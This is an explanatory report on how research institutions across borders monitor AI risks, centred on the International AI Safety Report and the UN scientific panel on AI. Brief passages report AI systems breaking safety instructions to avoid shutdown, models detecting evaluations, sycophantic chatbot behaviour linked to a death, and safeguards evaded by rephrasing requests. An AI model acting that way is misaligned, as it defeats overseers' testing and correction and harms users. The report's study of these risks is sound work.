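# Cross-border collaboration among research institutions for monitoring AI risks

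## What is monitored, by whom, and why across borders

Monitoring the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) means repeatedly collecting and assessing evidence about the harm that AI systems cause or could cause. Universities, think tanks, public research institutes and the staff of international organisations do some of this work, often with partners abroad, and pass their findings to governments. Much of it concerns general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems, such as the large language models behind chatbots, that can do many kinds of task.

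### Why one country's researchers cannot see enough

A few countries build the leading models, and nearly every country uses them. In 2025, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models, institutions in China 35, and those in the rest of the world 13, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Forty experts appointed by the UN General Assembly (the UN panel) wrote the report. The United States also held 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China held 15%. Over a billion people use conversational AI every week. Researchers in most countries are therefore studying foreign products, which they can prompt but cannot examine internally.

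Even researchers in the same country as an AI developer may have little access to its models. Private firms produced 91% of the notable models of 2025, and the United Nations panel found that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Some methods require access to the model itself. For instance, researchers can train a small program on a model's internal activity to predict whether the model is being honest, but for a closed model they can do so only if the developer gives them access. Experts have also moved to industry. In 2011, 42% of people with new AI doctorates stayed in academia; by 2022 fewer than 20% did, and over 70% went to industry, according to *How the global community can come together to understand AI’s risks*, a late 2024 essay from the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries).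 A few governments have set up AI institutes, public bodies that test advanced models, and their staff may get more access. Most governments, including many in advanced economies, lack the people to do this testing.

Models are also more likely to produce unsafe answers in languages with little machine-readable text than in English, and safeguards may not fit how people in a given place use the technology. The United Nations panel gives the example of a scam in East Africa that runs through mobile money platforms in local languages. A test team in London or San Francisco would probably not think to test for it.

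The same technology can have different effects in different countries. American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI have seen a relative fall in employment of roughly 15%, while Danish data show effects near zero on employment, hours and wages. The UN panel takes this as evidence that national institutions matter. The comparison is imperfect because the American figure covers only one age group, but anyone who had only one of the two studies would draw the wrong general conclusion. Reporting laws also differ. Providers of high-risk systems on the European Union (EU) market will have to report serious incidents to the authorities, while there may be no official record of a similar incident elsewhere.

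Collaboration is still difficult. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that AI's effects are harder to measure and predict than those of climate change, and more deeply entangled in geopolitical rivalry. Climate is a common comparison because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has summarised climate research for governments since 1988. The IPCC could rely mostly on public and academic science, and it had time. By the OECD essay's count, it took nearly a decade to launch and two more years to publish its first report. AI researchers have neither advantage. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026; the Safety Report), the second edition of an assessment that governments requested in 2023, calls the result an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may lock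 in measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed.

### Four kinds of evidence

Four kinds of material cross borders in this work:

- Published research. Example: Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop of 22 experts to list the unsolved problems in estimating catastrophic risks from AI.
- Incident records, which collect reports of AI incidents (events in which the development, use or failure of an AI system led to harm) and sometimes of AI hazards (events or circumstances in which a system could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet done so). Example: a report that links a user's death to a chatbot's habit of agreeing with whatever its users believe.
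- Test results, the product of evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. Example: laboratory tests in which AI systems broke their safety instructions to avoid a shutdown.
- Surveys of national policies and safeguards. Example: a count by the UN's trade and development body, which found 118 countries, most of them in the global South, outside the major discussions of AI governance.

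Published research comes mostly from rich, English-language settings. Incident records contain only what somebody noticed and reported, and according to the OECD essay, the hundreds of cases on file in 2024 were only a small fraction of the total. Coverage is probably poorest for open-weight models, because anyone can download them and the producer cannot see how they are used. In policy surveys, it is easier to count national strategies than to measure their effects.

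Test results have in some ways become the least reliable of the four kinds of evidence, although they look the most solid. A model may have memorised the answers during training. Many tests have also become too easy. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, the best score rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95%, which leaves little room to distinguish between strong models. A more serious problem is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues found that this had become more common over the previous year, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release.

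How should anyone combine such different materials? One answer is a risk model. The researcher first writes down a causal path from a hazard to a harm, then estimates how likely each step is. For a cyberattack with stages A, B and C, where each stage depends on the ones before it, the probability that the whole attack succeeds is

P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

Test results can inform the estimate for a stage that an AI system might carry out, and incident records can inform estimates of how often people try. A Bayesian network, a diagram of such dependencies with a probability attached to each, lets researchers revise the overall estimate as new tests and incidents come in. Jackson and colleagues see two obstacles. Experts find it hard to supply well-calibrated numbers, and the older methods from nuclear and aerospace engineering assume that one can list in advance the ways a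 system might fail, which nobody can do for a general-purpose system in an open environment. There is no consensus yet on best practice. For now, experts mostly combine the evidence in a scientific assessment, a report that evaluates and summarises existing research for policymakers without new experiments.

### Who takes part, and who pays

University groups draw salaries from their universities and project money from grants. A Harvard project on scientific advice was typical. It had a core grant from the US National Science Foundation and further money from the energy department, the space agency and several institutes and foundations, according to the acknowledgements in *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (Guston, Clark and colleagues, 2000). Academics can generally publish conclusions that their funders dislike, but funders influence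 research earlier by choosing which questions to fund.

Think tanks are research organisations that write mainly for policymakers. Most are non-profits funded by grants and gifts from foundations, governments, companies and individuals, so their independence depends on the number of funders and the terms of the funding. Think tanks and university research groups overlap, since some policy centres are part of universities.

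Governments fund AI institutes. The money can buy staff, computing power and sometimes early access to models, but a minister can also change an institute's mission or end it. Member states fund intergovernmental secretariats, the permanent staff of bodies such as the OECD or the UN. Because a secretariat answers to all its member states together, it has some protection from any single government but has difficulty criticizing a member bluntly.

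The usual remedy is to separate the writers from the organisation that supports them. Members of the UN panel serve in their personal capacity, and the UN disclaims their conclusions. The UK's AI institute and Mila, a research institute in Montreal, supply staff for the Safety Report, but its independent writers decide what goes into it. This separation protects the text but does less to secure the next edition, which still needs funding.

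### Three routes to government

A policy channel is the route by which a finding reaches people who make laws, rules or government decisions.

In the commissioned channel, governments ask for a report and experts deliver it. Twenty-eight countries and the EU launched the Safety Report this way. The UN panel's work is also commissioned, and Mila said its findings would next be presented to governments at a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026. Commissioned reports are guaranteed an audience, but that audience is not required to act on them.

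In the statutory channel, a law gives experts a formal role, as the EU's AI Act does for a scientific panel of independent experts (the EU panel). A law can also give experts influence without naming any. The code of practice under the AI Act calls on developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" risk modelling but, as Jackson and colleagues note, does not define the phrase. Researchers who settle its meaning will have some say in what companies must do, even if they hold no official post.

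The informal channel consists of meetings, private advice and people who move between research and government posts. It includes Track II dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts from two or more countries, held with their governments' knowledge. This channel may be the fastest of the three, but its influence is the hardest to prove because it leaves few documents.

### Two theories of expert influence

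Political scientists were asking when governments listen to experts long before anyone asked this about AI. In *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on knowledge and international policy, Haas (1992) gave the standard account of the "epistemic community", a network of professionals with "recognized expertise and competence" in a field and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge. Its members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project.

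Shared causal beliefs separate such a community from a lobby. Haas argued that its members would withdraw from the debate if new evidence undermined those beliefs, whereas an interest group would not. He gave the example of the ozone negotiations, where atmospheric scientists who worked for companies stuck to their scientific beliefs against their employers' immediate economic interests.

Politicians who don't understand a problem cannot tell where their own interests lie, so they turn to specialists, whose picture of the problem shapes which options look sensible. If the specialists then take posts in ministries and international secretariats, their influence lasts. The theory therefore predicts that experts have the most influence after a crisis or shock, when they agree, and when some of them hold positions in the bureaucracy. Under this theory, the distribution of power among states still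 limits what experts can achieve, and politics tends to decide the matter when the experts split into factions.

Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, reviewed the research that followed. Scholars had found that experts persuade more easily when they can reach top decision makers, when they shape the terms of the early debate instead of the final decision, when respected quantitative data exist, and when the issue concerns natural systems more than social ones. Cross added the hypothesis that internal cohesion makes a community more persuasive. She also described objections from David Toke and Ronald Krebs, who thought the theory takes access to politicians too much for granted. Krebs also asked whether experts might simply reflect their own country's culture and strategic interests, a concern that applies with some force to AI, where the United States and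 China lead and compete.

On this account, the prospects for AI monitoring are mixed. There is plenty of uncertainty but little agreement. In the surveys that the OECD essay describes, experts' estimates of when AI will reach given levels of performance differ by decades or even centuries. Many of the harms are also social. The two international assessments deliberately make no policy recommendations, so the people who wrote them have no common policy project in Haas's sense. By his strict definition, they look more like a profession than an epistemic community.

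The second theory is about organisations more than networks. In *Stabilizing the Boundary between US Politics and Science*, Guston (1999) studied the office that manages technology transfer at the US National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency. He called it a "boundary organization" and argued that it keeps the border between politics and science stable by acting successfully as an agent for both sides. He drew on principal-agent theory, which treats an organisation as an agent to whom a principal delegates a task. The principal cannot see everything the agent knows or does, so it uses incentives and monitoring. A boundary organization has two sets of principals, politicians and scientists, and both monitor it.

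Guston and colleagues set three criteria. The organisation must give both sides opportunities to make and use "boundary objects", which each side can use for its own purposes. A patent, for example, establishes a scientist's priority and gives a politician a measure of productivity. People from both sides must take part, often with professional mediators. The organisation must also be separately accountable to each side.

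One case is the Health Effects Institute, which grew out of a bitter dispute in the late 1970s between the US Environmental Protection Agency and car makers over the science of exhaust fumes. Each side paid about $3 million a year. The sponsors approved appointments to the board, which then acted independently. One committee chose and oversaw the research, and a separate one reviewed the results and published its critique alongside them. When the National Academy of Sciences examined the institute in 1993, it found that the research was of high quality but lacked relevance and timeliness. Balanced funding can therefore make research credible without ensuring that it is useful or that the institution survives. In 1995, a new majority in the US Congress that wanted to cut spending closed the Office of Technology Assessment, even though the office served both parties and had a reputation for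 neutrality.

Guston hypothesised that expert bodies carry knowledge into policy when they give both scientists and officials something they need and are accountable to both. The 1999 workshop checked only whether this was plausible. *Toward a general theory of boundary work* (Clark, Tomich and colleagues, 2010), a later study of agricultural research programmes, again found participation, governance and boundary objects especially important.

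The two theories differ on what happens when a panel's members disagree. Haas would expect politicians to pick the experts they like. In Guston's account, the panel could still matter, as long as governments and scientists both find its report useful, including the disagreements.

### When the arrangements began

- 2019: The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University in Beijing begin a Track II dialogue on AI and national security.
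- 2020: The AI Incident Database opens to the public. Brookings and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank in Brussels, start a dialogue between researchers and officials, the Forum for Cooperation on AI.
- November 2023: Governments at a summit at Bletchley Park in England request the Safety Report. The OECD launches its incident monitor.
- 2024: The Global Index on Responsible AI, which relies on researchers in each country, publishes its first edition. The AI Act, with its provision for the EU panel, enters into force in August. In November AI institutes from several countries hold the first meeting of what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network).
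- 2025: The first full Safety Report appears in January, and the UN General Assembly establishes the UN panel in August.
- July 2026: The UN panel releases its preliminary report, with a comprehensive one to follow in 2027, as the United Nations (2026) announced.

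## The International AI Safety Report

### The mandate from Bletchley Park

The Safety Report began at Bletchley Park, where the British government held the first AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed there to support a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The UK government's short statement *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) sets out the terms. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal and winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, to chair the work. Academics would write the report, a panel of representatives from the participating countries would advise them, and Britain would provide the secretariat. The writers were to summarise existing research and identify where more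 was needed, without recommending any policy or regulation.

The report was quick to set up because very few people made most of the decisions. As Pouget and colleagues noted, the British government decided the procedure alone and gave the chair full editorial control. The first mandate lasted only a year. Under the statement, a report was due before the next summit, which took place six months later. Bengio's team finished an interim version for that summit in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. The second edition came out on 3 February 2026.

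### The AI summits

The interim version and both full editions were timed for the AI summits, a series of meetings where political leaders, officials, companies and researchers discuss how to govern AI. The series has no underlying treaty or permanent organisation, and each host country largely shapes its own summit.

- Bletchley Park, November 2023: governments sign a declaration on the risks of frontier AI.
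- Seoul, May 2024: Bengio presents the interim version, and AI companies from several continents promise to publish plans for managing severe risks.
- Paris, February 2025: the first full edition is available to delegates.
- Delhi, February 2026: the second edition is available.
- Geneva, June 2027: the next summit.

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) lists the Safety Report among the series' main early achievements. Bengio was a co-author, so this is partly a self-assessment. The paper also argues that holding summits regularly turned early discussions into firm commitments, because companies that made promises in Seoul knew they would have to show progress in Paris.

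Governments had asked for the report, but the Paris summit showed that the host could still decide how prominently it was discussed. The French organisers called their meeting an "Action" summit, and *France's AI Action Summit*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, described a marked shift from safety to the adoption of AI. According to *Paris AI Action Summit Nationalism Beats Out Multilateralism* (2025), an analysis by the consultancy DGA Group, the organisers dropped panels on AI safety from the official programme at the last minute and moved the discussion of Bengio's findings to a side event.

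### From first plan to final text

The 2026 edition took about a year.

1. Planning ran from February to July 2025. Two advisers, one from Mila and one from the KIRA Center, a think tank in Berlin, helped Bengio prepare the edition.
2. A team of 34 people, Bengio included, wrote the text. The two lead writers were Stephen Clare, who works independently, and Carina Prunkl of Inria, the French national institute for computer science. Below them came three chapter leads, from the University of Oxford, the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen and the non-profit SaferAI. The remaining 28 writers came mostly from universities, think tanks and small research organisations.
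3. Outside specialists reviewed early drafts in their own subjects.
4. The team then combined the drafts and sent the whole text to a second round of reviewers. These were the Expert Advisory Panel, 24 senior advisers, about 30 civil society organisations and 18 companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.
5. The writers and the chair considered the comments and made the changes that they thought appropriate.

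The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, is 220 pages long and has 1,451 references. This edition draws on evidence published before December 2025, so its newest material was about two months old when it came out.

Governments take part in the report's procedure through the Expert Advisory Panel. Bengio and colleagues reported that twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated one member. Some of the nominees run public research institutes. Australia's representative was Liming Zhu, a research director at Data61, which is part of the national science agency. Germany's was Antonio Krüger, who heads the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), according to DFKI's *2026 International AI Safety Report published*. The panel gave only technical feedback and could not veto any of the text, and a seat on it does not commit a country to anything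 in the report.

In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute supplied nine of the secretariat's staff and Mila, where Bengio also works, supplied five. Britain also remains the senior partner in that the Crown owns the copyright, although an open licence lets anyone reuse the text, and the edition carries a report number from the British science ministry.

The ban on policy recommendations has been in place since Bletchley and is meant to let governments with opposed views on regulation accept the same evidence. Writers can still discuss how well a safeguard works, and the 2026 edition has a long chapter on managing risks, with a list of challenges for policymakers in each section. The difference between assessing a safeguard and recommending it is sometimes unclear. A minister could easily take one heading in the executive summary, "Layering multiple approaches offers more robust risk management",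 as advice, but the report does not tell any government to require those layers by law.

### What changed between editions

A yearly report turned out to be too slow, so in autumn 2025 the team added Key Updates, shorter reports on a single theme. The first, on 15 October, covered new capabilities and their implications for risk. The second, on 25 November, covered risk management and technical safeguards, according to the team's own announcement, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (PR Newswire, 2025).

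The 2026 edition is also narrower than its predecessor. It concentrates on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of what general-purpose AI can do, and drops bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope because policymakers most need help where the scientific evidence is weakest, and because other bodies, including the UN panel, can cover the broader social effects. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reported that Bengio also co-chairs that panel, which should make the division of labour easy to coordinate but also means that one scientist leads both international assessments.

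The third change was that the report discussed the future more explicitly. The OECD developed four scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, ranging from stagnation to accelerating improvement. Progress might stall because data or energy run short, for example, or speed up because AI systems start to do AI research. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, helped to produce forecasts of specific capabilities. Governments can use the scenarios to check whether their plans would work under more than one outcome, even if nobody can say which is likely.

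Forecasts in this field quickly become outdated. The 2026 edition projected that, at the current pace, AI systems would by 2030 complete well-defined software tasks that take engineers several days. By December 2026 the best models often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the projection already looks cautious.

### The main findings of 2026

Bengio and colleagues found that general-purpose AI had kept improving, especially in mathematics, programming and autonomous work, but that its abilities were "jagged", since systems that answered expert questions still failed at counting objects in a picture. They sorted the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects. Criminals and groups linked to states were already using AI in cyberattacks, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Several developers had added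 safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Fraud and fake intimate images were well documented, though nobody had good figures on how common they were. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, but were improving in relevant areas. Economists disagreed about the long-run effect on jobs. Early data showed no fall in total employment, with some signs of weaker demand for young workers in exposed occupations such as writing. Safeguards had improved, but users could still sometimes get round them by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated plans for managing severe risks, and most such measures were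 voluntary.

### How the IPCC does it

People who design scientific panels tend to start from the IPCC, which differs from the Safety Report mainly in what governments do. *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel* (Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell, 2025) describes the IPCC's procedure to inform a planned panel on antimicrobial resistance. The IPCC's 195 member governments decide to produce a report, elect the scientists who lead it, nominate authors, approve the outline and comment on drafts.

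The IPCC is best known for the last step of its process, in which government delegates and authors meet for about five days and go through the summary for policymakers line by line. The delegates challenge unclear wording, levels of certainty and anything that sounds like a policy prescription. They decide by consensus, so the authors have to find wording that meets every strong objection. If they can't, the differing views can be noted in the record.

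The long scientific chapters behind the summary go through a lighter procedure called acceptance. Governments agree that the chapters give a comprehensive, objective and balanced view, but they do not discuss each line. After acceptance, authors may change the chapters only to correct small errors or keep them consistent with the summary, according to an IPCC fact sheet (2024). A negotiated sentence in the summary can therefore lead to an edit in a chapter, although the IPCC requires authors to identify such edits in writing.

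The IPCC is far slower. Its sixth round of reports ran from 2015 to 2023 and involved more than 700 selected authors, and the seventh will end in 2029 or 2030, as Geden (2025) noted. An AI assessment that started at Bletchley Park and moved at the same speed would appear between 2028 and 2031. Most of the IPCC's time goes into reviewing a large literature and repeated rounds of drafting and review, and little into the approval session. A smaller AI panel with government approval would therefore not necessarily need seven years, though it would probably still struggle to publish two updates in one autumn.

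The Safety Report also gives its writers more independence than the IPCC does. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reports that delegates from large emitters and fossil fuel producers, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, weakened the message of the IPCC's 2023 synthesis during its approval. Pouget and colleagues mention a related accusation that the IPCC has made overly optimistic predictions for the sake of compromise. Delegates also ask for additions, and the summaries of recent IPCC reports grew by 17 to 53% during government review and approval.

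In return, the IPCC gets a stronger commitment from governments than the Safety Report can. *Governmental Approval* (De Pryck and Hulme, 2022) argues that approval makes member states active participants and gives them a sense of ownership of the content. A delegate who has spent a week negotiating a finding will have trouble dismissing it later. Hughes and colleagues add that officials learn the subject while they review drafts, which helps countries that cannot afford a national assessment. IPCC reports are also the recognised scientific input when governments take stock of their collective progress under the Paris Agreement every five years. No AI agreement gives the Safety Report such a role.

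Ownership is unevenly spread even at the IPCC. About 120 governments attend its plenary sessions, but only around 40 take an active part. Delegates from poorer countries who travel on the IPCC's trust fund may have to leave before the end if a session overruns. Some of the people Hughes and colleagues consulted doubted that line-by-line approval was necessary. They thought governments might feel sufficiently committed if they approved the outline and reviewed the draft, and the scientists could then decide the final text. The Safety Report is already close to that model. It lacks a formal vote on the outline, but adding one would take much less time than negotiating every sentence.

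### The United States withdraws its support

The American government backed the 2025 edition, which named the Department of Commerce, but not the 2026 edition. Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version.

Nobody outside the government knows why, and the Department of Commerce did not answer a journalist's question about it. Officials may have objected to the content, or they may have wanted less to do with international agreements in general. The second explanation fits the timing, since the United States had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization a month earlier. It also fits Vice President JD Vance's remark at the 2025 Paris summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Neither the United States nor Britain signed the summit's declaration, according to Tech.co's *US and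 UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration*, but Britain went on hosting the Safety Report, so a government's attitude to a summit declaration is a poor guide to its attitude to the science.

The United States is now the only country that was at Bletchley Park without a nominee on the Expert Advisory Panel, which New Zealand has joined. American involvement in writing the report has hardly changed. Nine of the 34 people on the 2026 team work at American universities, including Harvard, Stanford, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Eight of the 24 senior advisers work at American universities or research institutes, and the largest American AI companies reviewed the draft.

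The chair's editorial control helped because it let the United States comment on the Safety Report and then leave its name off. Under the IPCC's rules, a reluctant United States could have spent days contesting individual sentences, and the other countries would have had to accommodate it or record its disagreement. But the chair's control also makes it easier for a country to withhold its support. An American official who wants to ignore the findings can now point out that Washington never endorsed them, which matters because most of the leading developers are American. Bengio responded mildly that the more consensus there is around the world, the better.

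### Criticisms and replies

A text with more than 100 contributors may drift towards statements that none of them objects to. Contributors may also agree because of who chose to take part. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, a senior adviser to the report, have warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, has dismissed such fears and is not listed as a contributor. The reported agreement on the core findings is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement among a random sample of AI researchers would be.

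The report's procedure puts less pressure on writers to agree than the IPCC's does. No rule requires unanimity, and under a standard disclaimer the text need not represent the views of any individual contributor. The writers describe disagreements where they find them, for example over jobs and over whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. Panel members could also publish dissents to the interim version, and Ireland's representative recorded a concern that its tone was "excessively negative". A disadvantage of the disclaimer is that readers cannot tell which experts endorse which sentence.

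The choice of authors is a more serious weakness. Pouget and colleagues criticised the interim version for involving only a few dozen countries, most of them rich. In 2026, no member of the writing team listed an affiliation with an institution in Africa, Latin America or India, and only one came from an organisation based in China, the consultancy Concordia AI. Several writers work for groups that exist to study severe risks from AI, such as Apollo Research and the Centre for the Governance of AI. People who chose that career probably worry about such risks more than the average computer scientist does.

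The International AI Safety Report brings in a wider range of views at the review stage. The senior advisers include professors from Brazil, Chile and China, and the reviewing organisations include the African Centre for Technology Studies and companies from Kenya and Rwanda. Two well-known sceptics of predictions of AI catastrophe also took part: Sayash Kapoor of Princeton as a writer and his colleague Arvind Narayanan as a senior adviser. But reviewers respond to an outline that others have drawn up, and they have less influence than writers. The review is also not entirely external, since at least five organisations that reviewed the 2026 draft, including SaferAI and the Alan Turing Institute, also had staff on the writing team.

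The IPCC has tried to balance influence between developed and developing countries by requiring each chapter to have one lead author from each group. Hughes and colleagues found that the rule did not produce equal influence. The co-chair from the richer country usually had the technical support, and that country's research networks then dominated the assessment. A similar quota would probably help the Safety Report somewhat, but the writers' funding and staff would matter as much.

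Pouget and colleagues also objected to the report's scope and sources. The interim version left out recommendation algorithms and facial recognition, which already affect many people, and said little about benefits, which many governments care about at least as much as risks. The scope narrowed further in 2026. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the UN panel covers the omitted topics. The objection about sources is harder to address. The writers rely on published material and have no procedure for handling confidential company data or classified information. Company reviewers may correct mistakes in a draft, but they choose what to disclose.

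Because Britain plays the dominant role, the report could suffer if the government lost interest, but British support has so far survived a change of party. A Conservative government commissioned the work in 2023, a Labour government took over in 2024, and a Labour minister wrote a foreword to the 2026 edition. Mila's share of the secretariat means some of the experience is now outside Britain, but most of the secretariat still depends on British ministers.

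In 2024, Pouget and colleagues looked for a permanent host and found no ideal one. They considered three candidates:

- The network of national AI institutes has technical expertise and good contacts with companies, but its members were few, mostly rich and on friendly terms with one another. It was unclear whether China could join.
- The OECD has long experience of yearly expert reports, such as its *Economic Outlook*. Its 38 members are generally aligned with the West, and it usually needs all of them to agree.
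- The International Science Council, a non-governmental body that brings together scientific organisations from many countries, carries less political baggage. Its money often comes project by project, which would make a yearly report hard to guarantee.

They recommended against the UN hosting this particular report because they doubted that it could match the technical depth of a dedicated partner and feared that a parallel political process would compromise the scientists' independence. They also said that the British arrangement might have to continue until an alternative was ready, which is more or less what has happened in the two years since.

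People inside the project acknowledge weaknesses in how the summits are organised. In July 2026, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) published *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, an update of the 2025 memo from the Oxford Martin School, a research centre at the University of Oxford. They wrote that the series still relied on informal governance, agendas driven by the host and an ad hoc secretariat, which they thought limited its long-term effect on policy. Their remedies included a more durable secretariat, coordination of agendas between hosts, technical meetings between summits, and separate tracks for the governance of the most advanced AI and for wider public discussion. Bengio, two members of the Safety Report's secretariat and two of the report's writers co-wrote the update. These five know the problem at first hand, and they would also benefit from the stable secretariat they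 propose.

Informality has advantages. Governments held the first summit without negotiating a treaty and commissioned the Safety Report within two days of meeting. In 2025, Velasco and colleagues themselves called the ability to meet regularly without a formal framework a strength, and they suggested a small permanent team instead of a large bureaucracy. The summits' size may be a bigger problem than their informality. Chatham House, a London think tank, expected the Delhi summit to produce no meaningful agreement on governance because it had too many participants and agendas, and it advised developing solutions in smaller settings first. A permanent secretariat would not by itself make a crowded summit more productive, but it could keep the scientific findings on the programme whoever the host was.

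### The next edition

The next summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' announcement, *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), gives equal weight to the opportunities of AI and to its safe and responsible use, and does not mention the Safety Report. The third edition appears to have no public release date. If the team publishes shortly before the summit, as it has before, the third edition will come about 16 months after the second, and governments would depend on Key Updates in the meantime.

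## The United Nations scientific panel on AI

The UN panel answers to the General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a seat, whereas the Safety Report depends on the governments that choose to support it. In September 2024, an advisory body that Secretary-General António Guterres had set up in October 2023 recommended a scientific panel and a separate policy forum. Member states promised both that same month in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation, according to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026).

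### What resolution 79/325 asks for

The panel's terms are in resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The UN General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 26 August 2025. The panel's duties are to:

- publish one summary report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, based on existing research, with shorter thematic briefs when it sees a need;
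- keep the report "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive";
- present it at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society that the same resolution created;
- update the General Assembly up to twice a year.

The panel's mandate excludes military AI. The panel interprets this as also excluding malicious uses of chemical and biological technologies, to the extent that they concern the military.

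The resolution contains almost nothing on how the panel should work. In *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke attributes this to a disagreement between developing and richer countries. He negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries before he joined the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The developing countries wanted more say over nominations and a loose link through which governments could give the panel administrative guidance. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence, so the negotiators settled for a vague text.

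More elaborate designs were proposed earlier. An early draft, which the business group ICC (2025) quoted in its comments, had both an advisory committee and an expert committee. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, wanted to build on that draft. Their paper, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), describes a council of 40 member states, an expert committee of 15 to 20 people and four working groups. None of this was adopted. The panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to write its rules themselves, whereas the IPCC's member governments write its rules together.

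### Choosing the forty members

The 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates. According to *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, three UN bodies reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the education and culture agency UNESCO, and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Guterres then sent the General Assembly a single list of 40 names. In choosing them, he had to weigh expertise, geography and gender, and give "due consideration" to government nominees. He could not choose UN staff, or more than two people with the same nationality or affiliation.

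American and Chinese institutions produce most of the world's notable AI models, but because of the limit of two members per country, Americans and Chinese hold only four of the 40 seats. The members come from 37 countries, and Germany is the only other country with two.

The General Assembly appointed the whole list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 member states did not vote, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States had let the resolution pass six months earlier, but its delegate now called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The Inquirer reported that American officials also complained about the "nontransparent way" the UN had picked the members. Ukraine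 supported the panel but objected to its Russian member, whom the Ukrainian delegate accused of close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. The British delegate urged the members to agree on and publish rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements.

Members serve "in their personal capacity", representing neither their country nor their employer. The UN gives them the legal status of experts on mission, and each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. They keep their jobs, however, so balancing the panel by nationality does not guarantee a balance of interests. Oweke counted four members whose main post is at a large American technology company. Only two members sit on the panel as Americans, so at least two of those four have another nationality.

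Candidates had to disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep doing so. But the resolution does not require anyone to publish these declarations. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, objected that the public had seen none of them when the first report came out. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' interests in a searchable database, while at the IPCC a committee reviews declarations in confidence. Tucker and colleagues stressed that they had no evidence of capture, and Dignum had sat on the advisory body that proposed the panel, so the criticism does not appear to come from opponents of the panel. Their objection is reasonable, because a reader of the panel's findings on open-weight models, for example, cannot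 check which members work for a company that sells or releases such models.

### A report in four months

The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and released its Preliminary Report on 1 July. In between, it held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. Its co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. According to the United Nations transcript of the launch, Ressa said the members had written the text in about a month and a half, with figures through May, and mentioned a working group on AI's effects on people.

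The members had help from three United Nations University editors, who answered to the panel on content, and nine rapporteurs from bodies such as UNESCO, the ITU and the human rights office. The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinated the secretariat. According to Oweke, governments had preferred to spread the work across UN agencies rather than give that office the job, because the agencies compete for AI mandates and money.

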